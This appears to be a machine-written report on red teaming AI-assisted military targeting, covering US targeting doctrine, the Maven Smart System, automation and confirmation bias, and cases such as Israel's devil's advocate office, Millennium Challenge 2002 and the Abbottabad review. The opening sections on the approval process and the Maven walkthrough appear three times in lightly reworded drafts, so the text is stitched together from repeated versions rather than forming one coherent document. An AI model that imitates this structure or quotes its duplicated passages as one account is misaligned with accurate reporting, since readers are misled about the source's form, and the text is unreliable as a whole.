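# Red teaming of AI-assisted targeting decisions under time pressure

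## How a target is approved, and where AI and a red team come in

A red team is a group assigned to test a plan or judgement by arguing against it, from outside the group that made it. In targeting, before a strike goes ahead, someone who did not pick the target is meant to argue that it may be the wrong one. The US Defense Department included red teaming in its 2022 action plan on civilian harm.

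Armed forces now also use AI decision-support systems, which combine intelligence from many sources and propose or rank targets but leave the approval to a person. That person may have a few minutes or less to judge a proposal. Whether an independent challenger could test the proposal in that time, and whether this would improve decisions, are open questions. The answers depend largely on how approval works now.

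Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date this kind of support software to the 1970s, when it ran on hand-built decision trees. They also separate processing intelligence (what is in this image?) from nominating targets (what should we strike?), two jobs that people tend to lump together. A mistake in the first job can pass directly into the second.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

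The US process is the best documented, and its main public text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual on joint targeting. If a satellite image shows what looks like a rocket launcher parked beside a warehouse, the next steps depend mostly on how much time is available.

If planners already knew about the launcher and could schedule a strike, they would use deliberate targeting, a six-phase cycle. The commander sets objectives and the criteria for identifying targets. Staff develop and rank candidates, then compare the weapons and other means available for use against each one. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. During the cycle, the launcher has to pass vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind it, and validation, which checks that striking it would serve the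 commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may shoot). Waldman and Paradis (2022), in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, put the lead time at up to ten days, and typically no less than 24 hours.

If nobody expected the launcher, or it may drive off within the hour, the force uses dynamic targeting. The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, all within the current day's operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold both kinds of targeting to the same general standard of rigour, but they accept that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. They consider a target ready once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. Staff therefore do less work to meet the same standard, but outsiders can't easily tell how much less because the detailed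 manual, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

The two also overlap. Planners may prepare a strike on an "on-call" target days ahead, and the force then carries it out dynamically when the target appears. A red team could therefore raise some of its challenges to an on-call target well before the time pressure begins.

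A third route mostly bypasses the cycle. US forces facing a hostile act may strike in self-defence without even the shortened dynamic procedure. Waldman and Paradis cite an Air Force officer who told the *New York Times* that such strikes made up about 80 percent of US sorties against the Islamic State by late 2018. If that figure is roughly right, a challenger built into the formal process would not have covered most of that air campaign.

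### One target, step by step

The best-known AI decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It is the main software platform to come out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account of its functions.

Maven's role begins with finding targets. Its computer-vision models (software trained to recognise objects in images) scan satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, including our launcher. Previously an analyst had to spot targets, and often none was free, so some drone footage was never watched.

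Someone then has to establish what the object is. Positive identification is the required level of certainty that an object or person is the intended lawful target, which US forces usually express as "reasonable certainty". An Italian reservation to allied doctrine published by NATO (2016) places it in the "fix" step of dynamic targeting. Maven helps by putting radar, intercepted signals and video of the same spot on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into it in 2024. The yellow box is only a label that may be wrong. In the project's first deployment, in Somalia, more than half of the detections were incorrect, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, as recounted in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). The models have improved a good deal since.

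Staff also check the location against the no-strike list, a register of places such as hospitals and schools that forces are not to attack. Some sites are listed for policy reasons, so hitting one does not automatically breach the law of war, according to another of the reservations published by NATO. Maven's map outlines no-strike zones in blue. The list protects a site only if it is accurate and the people ordering the strike consult it. In 2017, American special operations forces working directly with a bomber crew had three 2,000-pound bombs dropped on the Tabqa Dam in Syria, which was reportedly on the list. Waldman and Paradis report that staff at the air operations centre in Qatar, which was supposed to be directing the air war, were surprised to learn of the strike.

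The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a given weapon would do to nearby civilians and civilian buildings. According to Defense Daily, planners work through the likely effects of different weapons and recommend ways to reduce the damage. The current instruction is classified. According to Waldman and Paradis, each kind of expected harm adds to a score, and a higher score brings stricter precautions and a more senior approver. The method is designed to keep the risk of collateral damage below 10 percent, or 1 percent where critical infrastructure is at stake. For the launcher, the estimate would cover the warehouse and anyone likely to be in it.

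The estimate takes the identification as given. If the "launcher" is a crane lorry with a crew of four, those four people are the target as far as the arithmetic goes, and a low score offers them no protection at all. I think this is the most important thing to understand about the existing safeguards. -- 

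## How a target is approved, and where AI and a red team come in

A red team is made up of people assigned to test a plan or judgement by arguing against it, from outside the group that made it. In targeting, before a strike goes ahead, someone who did not pick the target is meant to argue that it may be the wrong one. The US Defense Department took this up in its 2022 action plan on civilian harm.

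Armed forces now also use AI decision-support systems, which combine intelligence from many sources and propose or rank targets but leave the approval to a person. That person may have a few minutes or less to judge a proposal. Whether an independent challenger could review it in that time, and whether this would improve decisions, are open questions that depend largely on how approval works now.

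Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date targeting support software to the 1970s, when it ran on hand-built decision trees. They also distinguish processing intelligence (what is in this image?) from nominating targets (what should we strike?), two jobs that people often treat as one. A mistake in processing intelligence can carry directly into target nomination.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

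The US process is the best documented. Its main public text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual on joint targeting. Suppose a satellite image shows what looks like a rocket launcher parked beside a warehouse. The next steps depend mostly on how much time is available.

If planners already knew about the launcher and could schedule a strike, they would use deliberate targeting, which follows a six-phase cycle. The commander sets objectives and the criteria for identifying targets. Staff develop and rank candidates, then compare the available weapons and other means against each one. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. During the cycle, the launcher has to pass both vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind it, and validation, which checks that striking it would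 serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may shoot). *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) puts the lead time at up to ten days, and typically no less than 24 hours.

If nobody expected the launcher, or it may drive off within the hour, the force uses dynamic targeting, which takes place within the current day's operations. The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold both kinds of targeting to the same general standard of rigour, but they accept that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. They consider a target ready once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. Outsiders can't easily tell how much less preparation a dynamic target gets, because the detailed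 manual, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

Deliberate and dynamic targeting can also overlap. Planners may prepare a strike on an "on-call" target days ahead, and the force then carries it out dynamically when the target turns up. A red team could therefore challenge part of the case for striking an on-call target well before the time pressure begins.

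A third route mostly bypasses the cycle. US forces facing a hostile act may strike in self-defence without even the shortened dynamic procedure. Waldman and Paradis cite an Air Force officer who told the *New York Times* that such strikes made up about 80 percent of US sorties against the Islamic State by late 2018. If that figure is roughly right, a challenger built into the formal process would not have reviewed most of those sorties.

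### One target, step by step

The best-known AI decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, the main software platform from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Palantir is the lead software contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a detailed public account of the system's functions.

Maven is used at the first step, finding. Computer-vision models (software that recognises objects in images) scan satellite pictures and drone video, and a yellow box appears on the user's screen around each potential target, including the launcher. Before Maven, an analyst had to spot the launcher, and often no analyst was available, so some drone footage went unwatched.

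Someone then has to establish what the object is. Positive identification is the required level of certainty that an object or person is the intended lawful target; US forces usually express it as "reasonable certainty". In dynamic targeting it belongs to the "fix" step, according to an Italian reservation to allied doctrine that NATO (2016) published. Maven helps by putting radar, intercepted signals and video of the same spot on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into it in 2024. The yellow box is a label that may be wrong. In the project's early days in Somalia, more than half of the detections were incorrect, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, which Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. The models have improved since.

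Staff also check the location against the no-strike list, a register of places such as hospitals and schools that forces are not to attack. Some places are listed for policy reasons, so hitting one does not automatically break the law. Maven's map outlines no-strike zones in blue. These safeguards don't help if the people ordering the strike ignore the list. The Tabqa Dam in Syria was reportedly on the list in 2017, when American special operations forces, talking directly to a bomber crew, ordered a strike on it with three 2,000-pound bombs. Waldman and Paradis report that the strike completely surprised the operations centre in Qatar that was supposed to be directing the air war.

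The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a given weapon would do to nearby civilians and civilian buildings. According to Defense Daily, planners work through the likely effects of different weapons and recommend ways to reduce the damage; the current instruction is classified. Waldman and Paradis write that each kind of expected harm adds to a score, and that a higher score requires stricter precautions and eventually a more senior approver. The aim is to keep the risk of collateral damage below 10 percent, or below 1 percent where critical infrastructure is at stake. For the launcher, the estimate would cover the warehouse and anyone likely to be in it.

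But the estimate assumes the target has been identified correctly. If the "launcher" is really a crane lorry with a crew of four, the four are counted as part of the target, so the score can be low even if the strike would kill them.

Military lawyers (judge advocates in the US forces) advise the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement. In deliberate targeting, they take part in nearly every stage. In dynamic targeting, they sometimes cannot join the individual decision, but they must already have had a say in the procedure the commander uses. CSIS lists no Maven function that estimates collateral damage or checks legality, though the interface shows where civilian populations are.

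The decision then goes to the commander or whoever holds delegated authority. Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has said that this process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. Manson told the podcast host Jon Bateman that these models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find the targets (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*).

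## How a target is approved, and where AI and a red team come in

A red team is a group whose job is to test other people's plans and judgements by arguing against them. In targeting, this means that before a strike, someone who did not pick the target argues that it may be the wrong one. The US Defense Department took up this idea in its 2022 action plan on civilian harm.

Armed forces now also use AI decision-support systems, which combine intelligence from many sources and propose or rank targets for a person to approve or reject. That person may have a few minutes or less to judge a proposal. It is unclear whether an independent challenger could test the proposal in that time, and whether doing so would improve decisions. The answers depend largely on how approval works now.

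*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates support software of this kind to the 1970s, when it ran on hand-built decision trees. The paper also distinguishes processing intelligence (what is in this image?) from nominating targets (what should we strike?), two jobs that people tend to lump together. A mistake in processing intelligence can carry straight over into target nomination.

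### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The US process is the best documented. Its main public text is *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting. If a satellite image shows what looks like a rocket launcher parked beside a warehouse, what happens next depends mostly on how much time there is.

If planners already knew about the launcher and could schedule a strike, they would use deliberate targeting, a six-phase cycle. The commander sets objectives and the criteria for identifying targets. Staff develop and rank candidates, then compare the available weapons and other means against each one. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Before a strike, the launcher has to pass vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind it, and validation, which checks that striking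 it would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may shoot). Waldman and Paradis (2022), in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, put the lead time at up to ten days, and typically no less than 24 hours.

If nobody expected the launcher, or it may drive off within the hour, the force turns to dynamic targeting. The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, all within the current day's operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold both kinds of targeting to the same general standard of rigour, but they accept that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. They consider a target ready once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. It is hard to tell from outside how much less work goes into a dynamic target, because the detailed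 manual, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

The two also overlap. Planners may prepare a strike on an "on-call" target days ahead, and the force then carries it out dynamically when the target turns up. Part of any challenge to such a strike could therefore take place well before the time pressure begins.

A third route, self-defence, mostly bypasses the cycle. US forces facing a hostile act may strike without even the shortened dynamic procedure. Waldman and Paradis cite an Air Force officer who told the *New York Times* that such strikes made up about 80 percent of US sorties against the Islamic State by late 2018. If that figure is even roughly right, a challenger built into the formal process would not have reviewed most of that air campaign.

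### One target, step by step

The best-known AI decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, the main software platform from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Palantir is the lead software contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a detailed public account of the system's functions.

Maven is used in the first step, finding. Computer-vision models (software that recognises objects in images) scan satellite pictures and drone video, and a yellow box appears on the user's screen around each potential target, including the launcher. Before Maven, an analyst had to spot the launcher, and analysts were often so short of time that some drone footage went entirely unwatched.

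Someone then has to establish what the object is. Positive identification is the required level of certainty that an object or person is the intended lawful target; US forces usually express it as "reasonable certainty". In dynamic targeting it belongs to the "fix" step, according to an Italian reservation to allied doctrine that NATO (2016) published. Maven helps by putting radar, intercepted signals and video of the same spot on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into it in 2024. The yellow box is a label that may be wrong. In the project's early days in Somalia, more than half of the detections were incorrect, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, which Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. The models have improved since.

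Staff also check the location against the no-strike list, which covers places such as hospitals and schools that forces are not to attack. Some places are listed for policy reasons, so hitting one does not automatically break the law. Maven's map outlines no-strike zones in blue. These checks don't protect a site if the people ordering the strike ignore the list. The Tabqa Dam in Syria was reportedly on the list in 2017, when American special operations forces, talking directly to a bomber crew, ordered a strike on the dam with three 2,000-pound bombs. Waldman and Paradis report that the strike completely surprised the operations centre in Qatar that was supposed to be directing the air war.

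The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a given weapon would do to nearby civilians and civilian buildings. The current instruction is classified, but Defense Daily reports that planners work through the likely effects of different weapons and recommend ways to reduce the damage. According to Waldman and Paradis, each kind of expected harm adds to a score, and a higher score requires stricter precautions and eventually a more senior approver. The aim is to keep the risk of collateral damage below 10 percent, or below 1 percent if critical infrastructure could be affected. For the launcher, the estimate would cover the warehouse and anyone likely to be in it.

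But the estimate assumes the identification is correct. If the "launcher" is really a crane lorry with a crew of four, the crew are counted as part of the target, so a low score doesn't mean they are safe.

Military lawyers, called judge advocates in the US forces, advise the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement. They take part in nearly every stage of deliberate targeting. They sometimes cannot join individual decisions in dynamic targeting, but they must have had a say in the procedure the commander uses. CSIS lists no Maven function that estimates collateral damage or checks legality, although the interface shows where civilian populations are.

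The decision then goes to the commander or whoever holds the delegated authority. Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out the strike. The user can compare them by time, distance and fuel, order the attack from the same screen, and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has said that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added later. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that these models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find the targets.

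A 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina showed the whole sequence on a small scale. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a program that scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. Their confirmation was the only human judgement before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

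### What the throughput figures count

Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which draws on Manson's reporting. These are candidates that the system can move through its workflow, not targets struck. The figures are also thinly sourced. CSIS trace a fivefold gain from language models to one anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Manson quotes in her book, and the jump from 1,000 to 5,000 is probably the same claim.

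Two other figures of about 1,000 targets add to the confusion. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN) quotes General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, saying on the record that his command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". Prosecuting a target means acting against it, so he was claiming more than the ability to process targets. US forces also struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Manson's figure for the first ten days is about 6,000, or some 600 a day, far below the claimed processing capacity. She cautioned in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Some of those targets may well have come from lists that planners had prepared long before.

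Still, capacity matters to anyone who has to review the output. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If such a cell worked in two 12-hour shifts of ten without breaks, each candidate would get a little under three minutes of one person's time at 5,000 candidates a day, or about 14 minutes at 1,000 a day. No source reports a single cell handling 5,000 a day, so this is only an illustration of scale.

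CSIS also write that Maven can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigour or quality of judgement. That may be true, but their evidence is about speed and headcount, and they cite no measurement of how often the faster decisions were right.

### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new information as support for existing beliefs. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian harm monitoring group Airwars, illustrates it with a fictional strike. Software translates an intercepted text message as "launching soon", and the analyst's side goes on alert. When a drone later shows four people loading large boxes into trucks at a disused community centre, the analyst concludes that the boxes hold military supplies, but might have thought they held chairs without the text message.

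Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The usual example is an army officer, at first a sceptic, who told Manson in an interview that he quickly agreed with Maven's suggestions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media adds that he had little information about why the machine had flagged each target. The anecdote suggests automation bias but doesn't prove it. Fast agreement was reasonable if the objects on his screen were plainly tanks, and neither GZERO Media nor Kraus reports how many targets he accepted wrongly.

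The two can also reinforce each other. People start by believing the software's label, then interpret the video based on that belief. By the time the proposal reaches the approver, several staff may appear to agree independently, although they all started from the same detection.

### Who asks whether the target is wrong?

"Red teaming" has two meanings in this field, and people often run both together with legal review and with the approver's own judgement.

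A red team that challenges a decision works on one proposed target. Its members ask what else the object beside the warehouse could be, what evidence would distinguish a launcher from a crane lorry, and whether anyone has looked for that evidence. In this report, a "challenger" is any person, team or system that questions a single target in this way before the strike.

Red teaming an AI model means testing it with awkward or deceptive inputs, such as decoys or vehicles under snow, to find where it fails so that developers can try to repair it. Maven's use early in the war in Ukraine shows why this is worth doing. Manson says its algorithms were not suited to snow or to tanks, and the team had to retrain them overnight. But a test result describes a model's behaviour over many images. If testers found a model right 99 times in 100, it could still put forward 50 wrong candidates out of 5,000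 a day, and the test result would not identify them.

Lawyers review whether a strike on the target, as the staff describe it, would be lawful. A good lawyer will probe the description, but usually with the same intelligence as everyone else. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an inquiry after a mistaken strike would examine whether it had been reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including AI output. A commander's reliance on the intelligence can be reasonable even when the strike hits the wrong building.

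The human approver decides whether to strike and carries the responsibility. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in weapons with autonomous functions, but does not specify what levels are appropriate. An approver may well wonder whether the target is wrong while also weighing the mission, the danger to friendly troops and the chance that the launcher drives away.

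So only the red team that challenges decisions has "what if this is the wrong target?" as its whole job. Vetting comes closest among the existing steps, but it belongs to the slower, deliberate process, and a target that nobody anticipated may get only a hurried version of it. There are four main views on what to do about this:

- Put a challenger in the strike cell, the group that directs surveillance, confirms the target and orders the strike, so that someone argues against each doubtful target before the weapon leaves.
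- Challenge earlier, while planners are setting criteria and building target lists, or add no challenger at all, because an argument in the last minutes costs time and may let the target escape.
- Use a second AI system as the challenger, since software can look for contrary evidence at the speed at which other software proposes targets.
- Slow down or restrict the use of AI in targeting, on the ground that no reviewer, with or without a challenger, exercises real control at the present pace.

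## How armed forces have used red teams

Armed forces used red teams for decades before software began to propose targets. Enough is public about three cases to compare them: a standing unit in Israeli military intelligence, an American war game in 2002, and a review of the evidence before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden. The useful points to compare are who made the challenge, how long they had, what information they could see, and what the person in charge did with the result. None of these cases involved a single strike at a few minutes' notice. The bin Laden review is the closest, because the reviewers had to judge who lived in one particular building.

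### Israel's devil's advocate

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, had signs of the attack but still believed that Egypt would never start a war it could not win. Afterwards, Aman set up a small office for devil's advocacy, in which people are assigned to argue an opposing view whether or not they believe it.

On paper, the office was well equipped to challenge Aman's assessments. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes a staff of experienced officers whom the analysts respected. They regularly criticised Aman's assessments and sent their memos directly to the director of military intelligence and all major decision-makers. They also wrote papers on sudden changes for the worse that nobody else thought likely. Kuperwasser was well placed to observe the office but was not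 neutral, since until 2006 he ran the research division whose work it criticised.

Kuperwasser adds that any analyst could write a "different opinion" memo disagreeing with their own department, but few did. He says this was because the official assessment had usually absorbed the dissent already. Analysts may also have doubted that a memo would benefit them, although he says senior officers did not hold it against them.

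A Hebrew history of the office by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, reviewed in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, is less favourable. According to the history, a challenger who sets out to shock people wears out their goodwill and can lose touch with the discussions where analysts form their views. He then misses details, and the analysts dismiss him as unprofessional. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza recommend more dialogue and less confrontation. They also found that the office was most effective when the head of Aman trusted the person running it. They had access to internal documents, but this is their judgement rather than a statistical result. It suggests that the value of direct access to leaders depended on how the leaders used it.

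The best-known test of a military red team came in 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report that the unit's head challenged the prevailing view of Hamas four times before the attack of 7 October. He sent written notes to military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual assessment session on the 26th, and repeated his argument in front of the head of military intelligence the next day. This gave his superiors ten to sixteen days to act.

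The account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, when everyone knew he had been right. Still, he said the two notes had gone to a great many people, so a false claim would have been easy to expose.

He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. That was a good reading of Hamas's motives. As reported, the letter contains no claim that he foresaw the date or a mass ground assault. A leader who believed him might have raised the alert level, but would not have known which fences to guard.

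A sergeant in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, had no standing but had more specific evidence than the devil's advocate, who had access to the leadership but only a general argument. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email in which the sergeant told the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior officers that Hamas's attack plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

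The Gaza Division's intelligence officer is contesting the army's decision to blame him personally. According to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026), his filings say the division had scheduled a meeting to test the assessment of Gaza after the autumn holidays. Hamas attacked on the last day of the holidays. The sergeant was not on the list of attendees for the meeting.

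The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion article, comes close to concluding that the challenge was sound and the leaders did not listen. It says that senior officials ignored both of the unit's papers and that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff. It proposes training every analyst in techniques of challenge instead of depending on a few designated contrarians.

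But the unit's job included writing about disasters that nobody expected. If it had predicted a war every autumn, a busy general could reasonably have stopped paying attention. No public count of its warnings exists, so nobody outside Aman can tell whether the September 2023 warning was rare or routine. The Hebrew history doesn't settle this, because it judges the unit by whether it makes analysts compete over interpretations and expose their assumptions, not by whether its assessments turn out to be correct. That standard is fair for a unit meant to challenge other analysts, but it makes it very hard to show that the unit has failed.

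Agreement within Israeli military intelligence (Aman) was also unusually strong before the October 2023 attack. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people in the directorate gave warning in 1973 and its chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. In JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*, a former Aman officer who ran the branch analysing Hezbollah says that his own field, Lebanon, had a large network of analysts and collectors who challenged each other's assessments, while Gaza had a small group on whom everyone else relied. He also thinks the volume of data made things worse, since anyone with a false belief could easily find something to confirm it.

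Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza had worried about the same thing before the attack. As the directorate collected and automated more, a small challenge office could review a shrinking share of its output, and the office's staff fell behind technically. The army's inquiry into the captured attack plan was still under way in July 2026. Its head, Major General Roni Numa, said in remarks reported by Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* that some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. A challenger who sees only the transcript works from any mistakes the software made.

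The United States considered a similar office after the 1973 war. According to Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, proposed a challenge mechanism, but the agencies never created a unit or wrote a procedure for it. Marchio thinks the failed attempt helped prepare the way for the CIA's Red Cell, which began work after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

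### Millennium Challenge 2002

A red team can also challenge a plan by playing the enemy. In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran what was then the US military's largest joint experiment, with more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations. The aim was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly with better information and closely coordinated forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the "Red" forces against the American "Blue" side in a fictional Gulf war set in 2007.

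Van Riper had weeks to play, after more than two years of preparation. He had read the exercise's directives and analysis plan, but during play he could not see Blue's information, and filters on his computers removed Blue's true positions. This was sensible because a real enemy would not have had them either.

The rules limited Red's commander before the first move. They let Blue's ships sail into the Gulf unopposed, and they barred Red from starting any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. each day because the organisers lacked the staff to run the simulation around the clock.

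When Blue issued an ultimatum, Van Riper struck first. He launched part of the attack from commercial ships, and the simulated battle group lost in about ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024). OODA Loop reports that the target was 16 warships and amphibious vessels, while other accounts report that 19 ships were sunk.

What followed is disputed. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage for Red. When it emerged that a flaw in the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, he discounted every hit by those missiles and took one cruiser off his list of losses. But the exercise's control group counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and returned to play, as fully operational, several ships that the officer had judged out of action. Van Riper explains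 in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) that the control group worked back from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. From then on, Van Riper writes, Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy. The control group switched off air defences to clear a route for an airborne landing. It scripted a surrender on two of four disputed islands because Blue could not gather enough force to take them all. Blue also failed to find Van Riper's character in the simulation, so the controllers wrote in the character's location every day from 5 August until its scheduled death on 9 August.

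Van Riper called the exercise rigged and had an obvious interest in saying so, but his word is not the only evidence that it was scripted. He reproduces messages in which the control staff discuss which air defences to turn off. He also graded each restriction by its effect on the experiment and rated several as minor.

The organisers' decision to refloat the ships was defensible, because thousands of live troops were waiting to practise landings, some of the computers were also handling real operations, and the rehearsals could not continue with the fleet sunk. Treating the later phases as evidence that the concept worked is much harder to defend. Joint Forces Command nonetheless described the event as its "most extensive and realistic assessment" of its concepts so far. Van Riper gave the example of missile defence, in which Blue fired 67 more interceptors than the Navy would have owned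 even if deliveries had run a year early. He advised readers to draw no conclusions from the interceptors' success.

The same command had developed the concept, designed the test and employed the referees. A challenger in a strike cell could face the same problem if the commander who wants the strike also decides whether the objection counts. Van Riper's report stayed out of public view for 22 years. The transparency researcher Nate Jones requested it in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it in 2024 after five agencies reviewed it.

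### The house in Abbottabad

By early 2011 the CIA had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and suspected that bin Laden was living there. Nobody had a photograph of his face or a recording of his voice from the site. The journalists Peter Bergen (*Manhunt*, 2012) and Mark Bowden (*The Finish*, 2012) reconstructed what happened next, largely from interviews with participants.

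Late in April, Michael Leiter, who headed the National Counterterrorism Center, arranged for a few analysts who had not built the case for bin Laden's presence to review it within days. They had access to the intelligence, so they could test specific alternatives rather than raise general doubts. They considered whether the evidence might fit someone else, such as another wanted man or a criminal with good reason to hide. No alternative explained the evidence better than bin Laden did, but they were less sure it was him than the CIA's lead analysts were.

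President Obama heard estimates ranging from about 40 percent to 95 percent. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put the chance at around 60 percent. He told the president that the estimates differed because of the analysts' past experience, not because they had seen different information. Those who had spent years successfully tracking al-Qaeda were confident, while those who remembered the agency's mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons were wary. Obama concluded that the odds were roughly even and ordered the raid anyway. These figures come from recollections and vary somewhat between accounts.

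The review did not change the decision, and the most confident analysts were right that bin Laden was there. That doesn't make the review useless. If the tall man in the courtyard had been somebody else, it would now be known as a warning that the president overrode. Obama sent a ground force, which could identify the man, instead of bombing the house, partly because of doubt about who was inside. He also considered the risk to neighbours and wanted proof afterwards. The doubt, however, existed before Leiter's analysts started work.

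For targeting, the choice of method is perhaps the most useful part of the story. A commander who doubts a target's identity can choose an option that lets somebody look again before anyone shoots, instead of simply approving or rejecting the strike. A missile crew with a launcher on the screen rarely has that option, but a drone crew that can wait another half hour does.

### Schools, handbooks and techniques

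In 2004, after the invasion of Iraq, the US Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to teach red teaming. Soldiers mostly called it the red team school. Its longest course lasted about four months. Graduates joined headquarters staffs, where they were meant to question plans without belonging to the team that wrote them. The Army closed the school around 2021.

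The doctrine centre of Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a second edition of its *Red Teaming Guide* in 2013 and a third, renamed the *Red Teaming Handbook*, in 2021. In the 2013 guide, the red team tests the information and assumptions in a diagnostic phase, widens the range of possibilities in a creative phase, and attacks the proposed solution in a challenge phase.

NATO calls its version of red teaming alternative analysis and published a handbook for it in 2017. The method relies heavily on trained facilitators, who lead a staff through exercises in questioning its own work. This spares the staff an argument with outsiders but gives up some of the independence that defines a red team, because the people questioning the plan also wrote it.

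The three programmes share many techniques with civilian intelligence analysts. Three of those techniques would suit a doubtful target, and the supposed rocket launcher beside the warehouse can illustrate each one.

An assumptions check starts with one written sentence, such as "The vehicle beside the warehouse is an enemy rocket launcher." The group then lists everything that must be true for the sentence to hold, including unstated assumptions. For example, the image must be recent, the intercepted message must have come from this vehicle and not from one down the road, and no civilian lorry in the area can have the same outline. For each assumption, the group asks why they believe it, what could make it false, and whether the judgement would still hold without it. Most assumptions turn out not to matter. The group sends the few that the judgement depends on to someone who can check them,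 starting with the quickest to check.

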